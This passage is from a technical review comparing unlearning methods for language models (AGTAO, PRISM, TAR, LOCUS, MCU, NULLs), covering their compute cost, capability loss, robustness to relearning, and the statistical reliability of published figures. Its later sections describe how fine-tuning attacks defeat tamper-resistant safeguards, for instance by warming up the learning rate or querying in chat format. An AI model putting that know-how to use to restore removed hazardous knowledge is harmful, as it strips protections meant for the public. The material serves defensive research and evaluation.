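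The contribution of the gate itself is less certain. The paper describes the warm-up as one phase of the gating mechanism, so the version without the gate probably had no warm-up either. The paper also does not report how often the gate was open. The table is harder to trust because the version without the adversary forgot much less than SimNPO, a similar method with no adversary.

Li, Zhang and colleagues take a short gradient as a sign that the loss surface is fairly flat. This is a rough guide, because a gradient can also be short at the bottom of a steep valley. The gradient of AGTAO's forget loss fades as the forget text becomes unlikely, so the gate may open mainly after ordinary unlearning has already made that text much less likely.

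*FedAU2* activates its adversary for each user only while the adversary can still predict that user's sensitive attribute correctly. With an equivalent rule, language model unlearning would attack only the forget texts that the adversary can still restore. This would save computation and avoid further adversarial training on texts the model has already forgotten.

### Separating forget and retain gradients

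Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the forget and retain losses with respect to the weights. If the angle between them is greater than 90 degrees, a step that lowers the forget loss raises the retain loss. AGTAO discourages this by adding a penalty to the training loss,

$$\frac{1-\cos(g_f,g_r)}{2}$$

whenever the cosine is negative, and no penalty otherwise. The penalty is 1 for opposite gradients and 0.75 for a cosine of −0.5.

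As noted earlier, removing the penalty lowered TOFU's model utility from 0.59 to 0.39. Forgetting barely changed.

A stricter alternative is to remove the conflicting part of each update. The program subtracts from $g_f$ its component along $g_r$:

$$g_f^{\perp} = g_f - \frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

If $g_r=(1,0)$ and $g_f=(-1,2)$, the result is $(0,2)$, which is perpendicular to $g_r$. A small enough step in this direction leaves the retain loss almost unchanged. In AGTAO, the strict version gave a utility of 0.47, higher than with no separation but lower than with the penalty. Li, Zhang and colleagues say the penalty did better because it is more flexible.

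Yan and colleagues show that the retain loss can still change after projection, by an amount proportional to the square of the learning rate. The gradient $g_r$ also comes from a single batch of retain text, so the projection does not protect knowledge missing from that batch.

### PRISM

Yan and colleagues' method, PRISM, combines strict projection with perturbations of both activations and weights. It uses the attack on activations described earlier to train the probe, which then guides the model's activations towards the harmless class. At every training step, PRISM also moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the forget loss most steeply, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. To a first approximation, this adds a penalty of $\rho\,\|g\|$ to the forget loss, where $g$ is now the gradient with respect to the weights. The penalty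 favours flat regions, from which a short fine-tuning run should restore less knowledge.

They removed the parts one at a time while unlearning the Harry Potter books from MUSE. Every version scored zero on the forget set before relearning, so differences in forgetting cannot explain the differences in retained knowledge.

| Version | Retained knowledge | Retained, after 50 relearning steps | Verbatim recall of the books, after 100 relearning steps |
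|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 49.6 | 46.6 | 6.8 |
| No probe | 36.5 | 24.4 | 11.1 |
| No weight perturbation | 45.6 | 13.5 | 16.7 |
| No gradient projection | 32.6 | 1.3 | 15.7 |
| No probe and no projection | 30.5 | 21.5 | 17.7 |

*ROUGE scores from Yan and colleagues. The original model scored 69.4 on retained knowledge.*

Gradient projection had the largest effect on retained knowledge, preserving 17 points. The probe preserved 13 points, but the comparison run removed it entirely, so it is unclear whether training the probe against an adversary made any difference. The weight perturbation preserved four points and more than halved verbatim recall after relearning, but it made each training step take about a third longer.

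A sweep of the weight perturbation's size suggests that a difference of four points in retained knowledge could be chance.

| Size of the weight perturbation ($\rho$) | Retained knowledge | Verbatim recall after relearning | Knowledge of the books after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 45.2 | 21.4 | 43.4 |
| 0.008 (main setting) | 49.6 | 6.8 | 33.0 |
| 0.01 | 46.1 | 11.6 | 36.4 |
| 0.1 | 42.6 | 5.1 | 38.1 |

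*Scores before relearning and after 100 relearning steps, from Yan and colleagues.*

Raising $\rho$ from 0.008 to 0.01 lowered retained knowledge by 3.5 points and raised verbatim recall after relearning by 4.8, larger effects than such a small change should have. A hundredfold increase, from 0.001 to 0.1, lowered retained knowledge by only 2.6 points and cut verbatim recall from 21.4 to 5.1. Knowledge of the books, measured by questions, fell much less than verbatim recall and stayed fairly close to the original model's 45.9.

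Yan and colleagues also tried seven weights on the probe's loss, using MUSE's news articles. Retained knowledge stayed between 40.3 and 43.6, with no clear trend. All seven models recovered most of the forgotten news after 100 relearning steps.

PRISM harmed the models much more when used to unlearn hazardous biology. On Llama-2-7B, WMDP biology accuracy fell from 48.9% to 25.1%, but MMLU also fell from 41.8% to 26.2%, almost to the level of guessing. On Ministral-8B, MMLU fell from 64.0% to 38.5%. NPO with the prediction loss on retain text left Llama-2 with a higher MMLU score (32.1%) but removed less biology knowledge (35.6% on WMDP biology). The group did not test PRISM's parts separately on this task, so the perturbations may not have caused the drop in MMLU. The forget set also included requests from two general safety benchmarks, which made the task broader than removing biology alone.

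### Benign data during adversarial training

Sheshadri and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary training on benign examples was key to keeping adversarial training stable. They used UltraChat conversations as the benign examples when unlearning Harry Potter, and Alpaca instructions when unlearning hazardous knowledge.

In refusal training, a KL penalty on benign examples generally worked better than ordinary training on them. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the quality of the examples matters. Ordinary training pulls the model towards the dataset's answers, even if these are worse than its own, while the penalty keeps it close to its earlier predictions. They saw the advantage especially in more capable models, but they published results only for ordinary training on Llama-2 and the penalty on Llama-3, not for both methods on the same model.

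Developers can also repair some of the damage after training. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* averages the weights of the trained and original models, in proportions that keep accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, within five percentage points of the original. In unlearning, averaging with the original weights could bring back some of the forgotten knowledge, so a developer would have to repeat the forgetting and relearning tests on the averaged model.

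## What other routes to robust unlearning cost

A latent adversary searches over activations, but the relearning test changes the weights. A developer could instead train directly against weight changes, or drop the adversary and choose more carefully which parts of the model to alter. A developer who has not yet pretrained the model could also build it so that the knowledge from any one source can be switched off later.

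### Training against a simulated fine-tuning attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed TAR (tampering attack resistance) for models whose weights are public. TAR begins with an ordinary unlearning method called random mapping, which pushes the activations of forget texts in every layer towards random vectors, with a fixed vector for each token. The adversarial phase follows, and one outer step of it runs like this:

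1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps on text about the forget topic. Some of the simulated attackers train on benign text first.
2. At intervals along the way, test the copy on a held-out batch of forget text, with a loss that rises as the knowledge returns.
3. Compute the gradient of this loss at the copy's weights, average the gradients over the test points, and discard the copy.
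4. Add the gradient of a retain loss, computed on the original model, and update the original model once.

Computing the exact gradient in step 3 would require differentiating through all 64 fine-tuning steps. TAR avoids this by applying the copy's gradient to the original model, as if the attack had added a constant to the weights.

The choice of loss in step 2 matters. When the group trained the model to raise the attacker's prediction loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker then quickly recovered. They therefore rewarded high entropy instead, meaning predictions spread evenly over the vocabulary. By the end of training, this stopped the attacker at every step of the attack.

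### The compute for 48,000 inner steps

The group ran 750 outer steps. With one 64-step attacker per outer step, this comes to 48,000 inner steps.

The objective requires many attackers of different lengths at each outer step. Running 64 of them separately, with lengths from 1 to 64, would take 2,080 inner steps. But a 64-step run passes through the end points of the shorter runs, so TAR treats the points along a single run as separate attacks. To save more time, it computes the loss at only some of these points, for example every fourth.

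Even with these shortcuts, an outer step takes a lot of compute. The attacker updates all the weights, so an inner step takes $3F$, where $F$ is again one forward pass over a batch. If all batches are the same size, the total is

$$\underbrace{64\times 3F}_{\text{attacker}} + \underbrace{16\times 3F}_{\text{test points}} + \underbrace{4F}_{\text{retain loss}} = 244F$$

This is about 41 times the compute of an ordinary unlearning step and 15 times that of a step with a latent adversary that takes six attack steps at layer 4.

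Tamirisa and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight 80 GB A100 GPUs, but they report no running time. If every batch holds 64 texts of 256 tokens, 750 outer steps take about $4.5\times10^{19}$ operations. At 40% of peak speed, that is roughly 100 GPU-hours, or half a day on eight GPUs. The run with a latent adversary, estimated earlier at 33 minutes, had fewer steps and batches about an eighth of the size, so the number of passes explains only part of the difference.

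TAR also needs far more memory. A latent perturbation takes megabytes, whereas the attacker's copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes, and the gradients collected for the original model take about another 16. Both training loops also need optimiser state. The group moved the outer loop's state to the CPU while the attacker trained, and they list the overhead for larger models as a limitation.

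### General ability and resistance under TAR

The next table compares TAR with RMU. The arrows show accuracy on hazardous questions before and after further fine-tuning, averaged over 26 fine-tuning set-ups for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other topics.

| Topic | MMLU: original | MMLU: RMU | MMLU: TAR | Hazardous: original | Hazardous: RMU | Hazardous: TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3 | 65.8 | 54.7 | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 |
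| Chemical security | 68.2 | 67.6 | 56.5 | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 | 66.8 | 60.7 | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 |

*Accuracy of Llama-3-8B in per cent, from Tamirisa and colleagues.*

TAR lowered MMLU scores by 10.6 points on average, while RMU lowered them by 1.2. TAR held up better against fine-tuning, after which biosecurity accuracy was 35.2% with TAR and 64.9% with RMU. The MMLU scores leave out subjects related to the forgotten topic, so these drops don't include any loss of knowledge in those subjects.

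The adversarial phase, which trains against simulated attackers, accounts for less than half of the biosecurity model's 12.6-point MMLU loss. Random mapping alone lowered MMLU to 59.7%, and the adversarial phase lowered it by another 5.0 points. It also reduced accuracy on hazardous knowledge after fine-tuning from 61.6% to 35.2%.

A lower weight on the adversarial loss would have avoided much of the damage. With a weight of 1 instead of 4, the model scored 62.5% on MMLU and 39.9% on the hazardous questions after fine-tuning. The higher weight therefore reduced general ability by 7.8 points and increased resistance by 4.7 points. The lower-weight model also scored higher than random mapping alone, so the retain loss in the adversarial phase probably repaired some of the earlier damage.

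Longer inner loops made the model more resistant to fine-tuning. The group compared attackers of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and longer attacks kept the loss on forget text high for more of a 1,000-step fine-tuning run. They present this as a way to trade compute for robustness, but give no MMLU scores for the shorter loops.

Some of TAR's resistance comes from the model breaking down under fine-tuning. When hazardous accuracy stayed low after fine-tuning, accuracy on the retained subjects was low too. In a version without random mapping, fine-tuning lowered average hazardous accuracy from 47.3% to 35.5%. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this breakdown acceptable because the attacker then has to preserve the model's general ability, but they acknowledge that it also affects benign users whose data happen to contain forget text. Fine-tuning on clean economics text worked normally, raising accuracy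 on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% and hazardous accuracy by only two points.

Tamirisa and colleagues did not test a latent adversary, but Che and colleagues included both approaches in the comparison described earlier, fine-tuning all the weights in each case. The TAR model scored six points lower on MMLU than the one trained with RMU and a latent adversary, and it could hardly write long answers. Tamirisa and colleagues tested their unlearned models only with multiple-choice questions, so they could not have seen a collapse in writing. They did use MT-Bench to test a version of TAR that protects refusals, and the score fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

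### LOCUS: locating the knowledge before training

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, use no adversary. Their method, LOCUS, spends most of its compute on analysis before the weights change:

1. Pair hazardous questions with benign rewritings on the same topic. Swap activations between the two, one part of the model at a time, and record how much each swap changes the model's preference for the correct answer. Keep the most influential parts and mark 1% of their weights as editable.
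2. Find the directions in which hazardous and benign activations differ most. Take out whatever these directions share with ordinary text, and remove the remainder from the weight matrices.
3. Train for 100 steps to weaken the knowledge further. Update only the editable weights, and project each update away from directions that affect the retain loss.

Das and Roy measured running time and peak memory on one A100 GPU. The table also lists general ability, which is an average over five tests, given as a share of the original model's scores. The last three columns give WMDP biology accuracy after unlearning and after fine-tuning on 100 held-out questions.

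| Method | Minutes | Memory (GB) | General ability (%) | Unlearned | After 25 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 42.5 | 54.2 | 87.4 | 38.9 | 61.0 | 64.5 |
| Representation-based method | 18.2 | 32.6 | 94.0 | 42.3 | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| LOCUS | 32.5 | 38.4 | 95.8 | 37.8 | 44.5 | 58.4 |

*Results for Qwen3-8B from Das and Roy. The original model scored 64.8% on WMDP biology.*

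LOCUS took 32.5 minutes, 1.8 times as long as the representation-based method, and 14 of those minutes went to locating the knowledge. It mostly delayed relearning rather than preventing it. After 100 steps, the model had regained about three quarters of the lost accuracy, while models unlearned with the other two methods had regained nearly all of it.

Biology accuracy also stayed well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the good general score may partly reflect incomplete forgetting. When Das and Roy raised the editable share of the weights from 1% to 5% in a separate sweep, average accuracy on hazardous questions fell by another 2.4 points and general ability fell by 4.3 points. Their task was easier than usual in one respect, because they trained on some WMDP questions and tested on others, whereas most groups train on technical documents.

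They also report that LOCUS is 34 times faster than full retraining, which took 18.5 hours on the same GPU. In that time, an A100 running at 40% of peak speed could train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 170 million tokens. That is far too few to pretrain such a model without the forget set, so the "full retraining" must have been a long fine-tuning run.

### Minor component unlearning

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the reason that relearning is so fast. Activations vary a lot along a few directions, the dominant components, and very little along the rest. The group found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components and that relearning restores these first. Under a simplified, linear model of training, the share of the change along direction $k$ that $T$ relearning steps reverse is about

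$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction and $c$ is a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Minor component unlearning (MCU) therefore removes the mean and the dominant components from the activations before computing the forget loss. The group added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks away from their original direction. They also used CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), an existing filter that removes common directions from each weight update. For comparison, they tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which perturbs the weights at each step much as PRISM does.

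| Method | Biology: MMLU | Biology: unlearned → relearned | Cyber: MMLU | Cyber: unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 64.0 | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 52.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 |
| RMU, MCU | 46.5 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 49.3 | 28.8 → 53.9 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 65.0 | 20.2 → 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, SAM | 64.9 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 65.3 | 26.2 → 28.5 |
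| MLP Breaking, CIR, MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 64.7 | 25.9 → 31.6 |

*Results for Llama-3.1-8B in per cent, from Xiao and colleagues.*

The best combinations lost less than one point of MMLU and regained little hazardous knowledge. Most of this benefit came from MLP Breaking and CIR. Adding MCU to plain RMU lowered relearned accuracy by about one point, while adding it to MLP Breaking and CIR lowered it by 3.3 points for biology and 5.6 for cybersecurity. SAM did even better on cybersecurity, but this result is in the paper's appendix and not in its main table.

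These differences were measured on only about 29 biology and 41 cybersecurity questions, because Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned on 80% of the forget set and tested on the other 20%. RMU is also an unusually weak baseline here. They kept training until the forget score was near guessing, which lowered MMLU by up to 20 points, compared with 1.5 or less in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests.

Removing the dominant components adds almost no computation to a training step, but MCU needs more steps. To reach the same level of forgetting as MLP Breaking with CIR, it took 231 steps instead of 154 for biology and 208 instead of 96 for cybersecurity. That multiplies training compute by 1.5 and 2.2, similar to adding a latent adversary to GA or NPO. At equal forgetting, MCU's relearned accuracy was 4.2 points lower for biology and 6.3 points lower for cybersecurity.

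MCU should also take less tuning than a latent adversary, since its main new setting is the number of components to remove. MMLU stayed between 64.4% and 64.9% when removing anywhere from 2 to 32 components. Resistance was also fairly stable, except that removing only two components made it much weaker for biology.

### Models built to be unlearnable

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) use pretraining to prepare models for later unlearning. In their models, called NULLs, each feed-forward layer has some neurons that are active for all text and a large pool of "sink" neurons. Each source, such as a Wikipedia article, activates its own small random selection of sinks. Facts found in only one source tend to be stored in its sinks, because updates from other sources disturb them less often there. To unlearn a source, the developer stops activating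 its sinks, which requires no further training.

The group trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. It had 500 shared neurons per layer, a pool of 8,000 sinks, and 100 sinks per article. Switching off an article's sinks removed the facts found only in that article and left facts that also appeared elsewhere almost unchanged, as in a model retrained without the article. NPO and GA damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. NULLs therefore avoided the loss of neighbour knowledge that is common in ordinary unlearning.

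To test robustness, the group trained another model on web text and the Harry Potter books, switched off the books' sinks, and fine-tuned the model on part of the books. The model relearned the rest no faster than one that had never seen the books. An ordinary model that had unlearned the books with NPO recovered them within ten steps.

Pretraining NULLs takes little more compute than pretraining a standard model of the same size, since the only added step is multiplying the activations by a mask. Average accuracy on four general tests was 56.0% for NULLs and 55.5% for the standard model. But models this small have little ability to lose. On one of the four tests, they scored 53% and 51%, when guessing would score 50%.

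A developer who already has a trained model would have to pretrain a new one. The Wikipedia model was trained on about 32 billion tokens in total, which takes roughly $1.9\times10^{20}$ operations, or 430 GPU-hours on an A100 at 40% of peak speed. That is about four times the estimate for TAR, though the model is an eighth of the size. The developer must also define the sources before training, and a later request may not match any of them. When the model is in use, a program has to choose which source's sinks to activate for each prompt, and it can pick only one.

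Anyone with the weights could switch the sinks back on, so releasing the model openly would require deleting them. Deleting one article's sinks removes 1.25% of the pool, so each remaining article loses about one of its 100 sinks. After 55 deletions, half the pool would be gone. With a few thousand large sources instead of millions of articles, removal requests should be rarer and the problem smaller.

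### Comparison at equal compute

The papers on LOCUS, MCU and NULLs do not use a latent adversary as a baseline, so no matched comparison exists for these methods. For the latent adversary and three of the other components, published results compare the same base method with and without the component.

| Added component | Compute multiplier | MMLU | Biology accuracy after relearning | Relearning test |
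|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversary, added to RMU | 4 to 10 | −1.2 | −7.3 | Up to 20 steps on two texts |
| TAR's attackers, added to random mapping | About 40 | −5.0 | −26.4 | 500 steps, average of 26 set-ups |
| MCU, added to MLP Breaking with CIR | 1.5 | −0.3 | −3.3 | 100 epochs on 80% of the forget set |
| SAM, added to MLP Breaking with CIR | About 1.5 | +0.1 | +1.7 | 100 epochs on 80% of the forget set |

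*Changes in points on WMDP biology. The first row uses Sheshadri and colleagues' scores, the second those of Tamirisa and colleagues, and the last two those of Xiao and colleagues. The multipliers are estimates, except for MCU's, which is the ratio of training steps at equal forgetting.*

TAR's attackers lowered relearned accuracy by 5.3 points per point of MMLU lost, and the latent adversary lowered it by 6.1. These rates are similar, but TAR's models faced a much harder test, with 500 steps of fine-tuning compared with at most 20 for the others. Latent adversaries have given little protection against longer fine-tuning, as in *Deep Ignorance*. TAR therefore seems to make models more resistant to weight changes, but to require much more compute and reduce general ability much more.

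MCU had less room to improve on its base method, which already resisted relearning well. Adding a latent adversary to MLP Breaking with CIR, and training it for the same compute as the version with MCU, would show whether the adversary or MCU uses that compute better.

At equal compute, a method that uses less compute per run also gets more attempts at finding good settings. One TAR run takes as much compute as about 15 equally long runs with a latent adversary, enough for the search over layers and norm budgets described earlier. A single run of RMU with a latent adversary takes as much compute as up to ten plain RMU runs, which a developer could use to try different learning rates and retain weights. The published comparisons set the amount of tuning separately for each method, and none of them holds total compute equal.

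## How far the reported figures can be relied on

Many of the capability losses discussed so far are one or two points on a benchmark. A difference that small could come from the choice of test questions, from random variation in training, or from tuning one version more carefully than the other. Some of the published figures also contradict one another.

### Noise from test questions and training runs

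Sheshadri and colleagues used 1,000 questions in each evaluation. If a model can answer 58% of all such questions, its score on a random sample of 1,000 has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58\times 0.42}{1000}}\approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 points. For the difference between two models tested on separate samples, the standard error is 2.2 points. The 1.2-point MMLU loss from adding the adversary to RMU would be well within that.

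The noise shrinks when both models answer the same questions, as they probably did here. An unusually hard sample lowers both scores, so most of its effect cancels out in the difference. Only the questions on which one model is right and the other wrong still matter. If $b$ is the share that only the first model gets right, $c$ the share that only the second gets right, and $n$ the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is

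$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a model trained with an adversary scores 1.2 points lower on a 1,000-question test than a model trained without one, and that on 10% of the questions only one of the two is right. The model trained with the adversary then lost 56 correct answers and gained 44, and the standard error of the difference is 1.0 point. If the models differ on only 4% of the questions, the standard error is 0.6 points. Chance could explain the loss in either case. Papers usually publish only total scores, so readers cannot work out how many answers were lost and how many were gained.

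However, the sample may have been larger than 1,000 questions. The group's evaluation program, lm-evaluation-harness, can apply its limit to each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately. If it did so here, nearly all of the benchmark's 14,042 questions would have been included, and the standard error of a single score would be about 0.4 points.

Results also vary between training runs, because the batch order, RMU's random vector and the adversary's starting point can all change. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each WMDP version with three random seeds and reported the standard errors across runs.

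| Score | Without adversary | With adversary | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval, RMU | 35.8 ± 0.2 | 33.7 ± 0.6 | −2.1 | 0.6 |
| MMLU, Harry Potter | 45.6 ± 0.3 | 43.9 ± 0.6 | −1.7 | 0.7 |
| Biology after relearning, GA | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 55.4 ± 3.8 | −7.6 | 4.1 |
| Cyber after relearning, GA | 42.2 ± 0.9 | 40.0 ± 1.1 | −2.2 | 1.4 |
| Biology after relearning, RMU | 50.3 ± 5.8 | 43.0 ± 7.4 | −7.3 | 9.4 |
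| Cyber after relearning, RMU | 35.0 ± 1.2 | 31.0 ± 2.0 | −4.0 | 2.3 |

*Scores in per cent with standard errors, from Sheshadri and colleagues. The last column is calculated from theirs.*

With three runs per version, a difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error to pass a conventional significance test. The AGIEval loss passes, but none of the four relearning results does, so the evidence for this loss is firmer than the evidence for the benefit. All four relearning differences are in the same direction, which suggests a real gain, although the biology and cybersecurity scores come from the same models and so are not independent. The earlier estimate of 6.1 points of robustness per point of MMLU is very imprecise because it used the biology result for RMU.

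More seeds would not remove the noise that comes from the choice of questions, because every run probably used the same ones. In all six rows, scores also varied more between runs for the adversarial version than for the plain one. This suggests that the result of a single adversarial run is less predictable, although the pattern does not hold for every score in the paper and three runs are too few to measure the spread well.

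Yuan and colleagues averaged their RWKU results over ten people and give no standard errors. Ten people have about 570 neighbour questions in total. If each answer were either right or wrong, a score of 70% would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, and the difference between two models would have one of at most about 2.7. With NPO, the adversary lowered neighbour scores by 6.0 to 11.8 points, which is always more than twice that. Variation between people and between training runs would add to the noise, but the loss of neighbour knowledge is still better supported than any loss on their general tests.

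The truthfulness scores are noisier than an average over ten models should be. All 26 are multiples of 0.2, as they would be if each came from exactly 500 answers, either from one model answering 500 questions or from ten models answering 50 each. The standard error is about 2.1 points either way, so most of the individual changes in truthfulness could be due to chance. Averaging the changes over the 12 pairs reduces the noise, but by less than it would if the pairs were independent, because they probably share their questions.

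Li, Zhang and colleagues averaged their TOFU and MUSE results over three evaluations. They do not say whether these were three training runs or three tests of one model. On WMDP, their scores for the two 100-question MMLU subjects are all whole numbers, which suggests a single evaluation.

### Tuning and selection

Picking the best of several runs makes a method look better than it is. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will on average be 1.5 points too high, which is more than the MMLU loss from adding the adversary to RMU. A developer can avoid this bias by choosing the settings on one set of questions and reporting scores on another.

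Unequal tuning can make an adversary look less or more harmful to a model's capabilities than it is. If a group tunes the adversarial version but leaves the baseline at poor settings, the adversary seems to do little harm or even to help. This may have contributed to the MMLU gain with GA. If a group instead adds an adversary while keeping settings that suit the plain method, the harm may look too great. In their RMU experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues kept the retain weight and target length that RMU's developers had chosen for use without an adversary.

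In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a defence's results can depend on its settings. Their framework tests whether models keep refusing harmful requests after an attacker has changed the weights or activations, which is a different task from unlearning. They trained two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, on three models with default settings and again with settings found by a search. The tuned version lost less general ability in five of six cases. With tuning, the drop in score on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU, scored from 0 to 1) shrank from 0.14 to 0.08 for Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 0.13 to 0.07 for TAR on the base model. The search selected settings for resistance to attack, not general ability, so the improvement does not simply come from picking the highest MMLU-Pro score. But each score is based on 560 questions and has a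 standard error of about 0.02.

Yuan and colleagues used the same loss weights with and without the adversary, but they swept layers and attack steps for the adversarial version and had no equivalent sweep for the baseline. They also chose the best checkpoint on MUSE, which makes both versions look better than a typical checkpoint and can shift the difference between them in either direction.

Che and colleagues also selected checkpoints, but they publish their rule:

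$$S=\frac{\text{drop in WMDP score}-\text{drop in general ability}}{\text{original WMDP score}-\text{score from guessing}}$$

For RMU this gives $(0.44-0.06)/0.45=0.84$, and for RMU with the adversary $(0.38-0.05)/0.45=0.73$, which match the paper's table. The rule subtracts any loss of general ability, so it favours checkpoints with little damage and tends to understate that loss. Both versions use the same listed settings, including a retain weight of 90 and a target length of 20. The group tuned these for steady progress across the checkpoints and a high score at the end, but does not say how much of the tuning it did with the adversary in place.

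Li, Zhang and colleagues tuned AGTAO's layer and number of attack steps on TOFU, one of the benchmarks they report. They may have tuned their baselines less. SimNPO and the three versions of NPO all left WMDP-cyber accuracy almost unchanged, probably because their settings were unsuitable, so part of AGTAO's advantage over these four related methods may come from tuning.

### Figures that contradict one another

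The abstract of Yuan and colleagues' paper gives the reduction in neighbour knowledge as less than 11.6%, and the introduction gives it as less than 11.3%. Their results table shows larger relative reductions in five of the 12 pairs, including 15.7% for NPO on Llama-3 and 41.3% for GA on Llama-3.1, both without a retain loss. The average over all 12 pairs is 11.3%, so the introduction probably reports an average as if it were an upper limit. The average over the six NPO pairs is 11.9%.

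The abstract also reports an improvement in forgetting of over 53.5%. The NPO pairs average 53.9%, but the GA pairs average only about 22%. The reported improvement therefore seems to cover NPO alone, while the reported cost seems to cover both methods.

A third headline figure, that optimised strings of tokens recovered unlearned knowledge in 55.2% of questions, is probably the total score under attack. According to the same paper, the attack raised the score by at most 15.25 points. NPO models scored about 40 without the attack. The share of forgotten answers it recovered would therefore be much smaller than 55.2%.

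Li, Zhang and colleagues score remaining knowledge on TOFU as the mean of four measures that each run from 0 to 1. The mean cannot exceed 1, but their main table gives 1.44 for GA with the prediction loss on retain text.

The test of AGTAO without the adversary is a larger problem, because it provides the main evidence for what the adversary contributes. That version scored 0.94 for remaining knowledge, slightly above the 0.91 of the model before unlearning. Its privacy score, which measures how well an attacker can tell whether a text was in the training data, was 0.21, compared with 0.98 before unlearning and 0.5 for guessing. The difference in remaining knowledge could be noise, and the penalty on conflicting updates might have blocked forgetting altogether, but the change in the privacy score does not fit a model that forgot nothing.

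Li, Zhang and colleagues credit their latent adversarial training (LAT) baseline to Abbas and colleagues, whose paper is about how such training changes a model's representation of refusal. The loss that Li, Zhang and colleagues print for this baseline has no retain term and has the same form as the forget loss in Sheshadri and colleagues' GA experiments. If they ran it as printed, the adversary is not the only difference between LAT and RMU. Their appendix also gives the same question and answers as an example from both MUSE's forget set and its retain set.

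The other two papers contain smaller discrepancies. Che and colleagues write that all their fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes attacks with 50 steps on 400 examples. Sheshadri and colleagues report a standard error of 0.06 for the AGIEval score of GA with the adversary, about ten times the other standard errors in that column. A zero is probably missing. If 0.06 is correct, the 1.9-point gain over plain GA can't be distinguished from noise.

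### Tests by other groups

The paper by Che and colleagues shares three authors with the one by Sheshadri and colleagues, so it is only a partly independent test of RMU with a latent adversary. It uses a different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a wider range of attacks, with five on the prompt and six on the activations or weights. Che and colleagues found that adding the adversary caused almost no further loss of general ability, as described earlier, but brought no benefit. The strongest prompt attack raised WMDP biology accuracy from 26% to 34% for plain RMU and from 32% to 39% with the adversary. The strongest attack on the activations or weights raised it to 57% for plain RMU and 64% with the adversary. The model trained with the adversary scored higher both before and after the attacks, and the increases were nearly the same for the two models.

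These results conflict with the lower relearned scores that Sheshadri and colleagues reported. A weak adversary could explain why adversarial training neither reduced capability nor improved resistance to relearning here, but the listed settings omit the adversary's perturbation layer, norm budget and number of attack steps. Removing the protection took very little training, as a single update on 64 benign biology texts raised biology accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods.

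Yan and colleagues' test on the Harry Potter books, described earlier, is more independent. It also found no protection against relearning.

TAR has had more scrutiny. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) used the original code to repeat three of the original fine-tuning attacks on the public TAR model. They ran each attack five times, shuffling the training data differently each time. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third recovered about 45% accuracy on WMDP biology. In the repeated runs, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning.

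Repeated attempts matter because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If an attack works 30% of the time, the probability that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is $1-0.7^5$, or 83%. An average over attacks, such as the relearned accuracy of 35.2% reported for TAR, can therefore hide the fact that a persistent attacker would break the defence.

Qi and colleagues also investigated why some attacks failed. They found very large gradients in the first few fine-tuning steps, which probably damaged the attacked model before it could relearn. Raising the learning rate slowly over 100 steps and then lowering it largely avoided the problem and made the attack reliable. Fine-tuning on TAR's own retain set also brought back most of the hazardous knowledge, although that set should not contain it.

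The first public version of TAR scored about 25% on WMDP biology in the standard test, but over 45% when the questions were put in the model's usual chat format and its full answers were read. The second version no longer had this weakness, but it was oversensitive to benign biology questions and lost a notable amount of general ability when tested on a wider set of tasks than the original paper had used. A score for lost ability is therefore hard to interpret when the forgetting may depend on the format of the test.

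Hossain and colleagues found a large loss of capability in the public TAR model that protects refusals. It scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Of the 27 points lost, 8 came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Che and colleagues also found that their TAR models had lost much of their ability, but in their own runs they used only 200 outer steps with 16 inner steps each, compared with the original 750 and 64. The loss therefore appeared under several different settings and tests.

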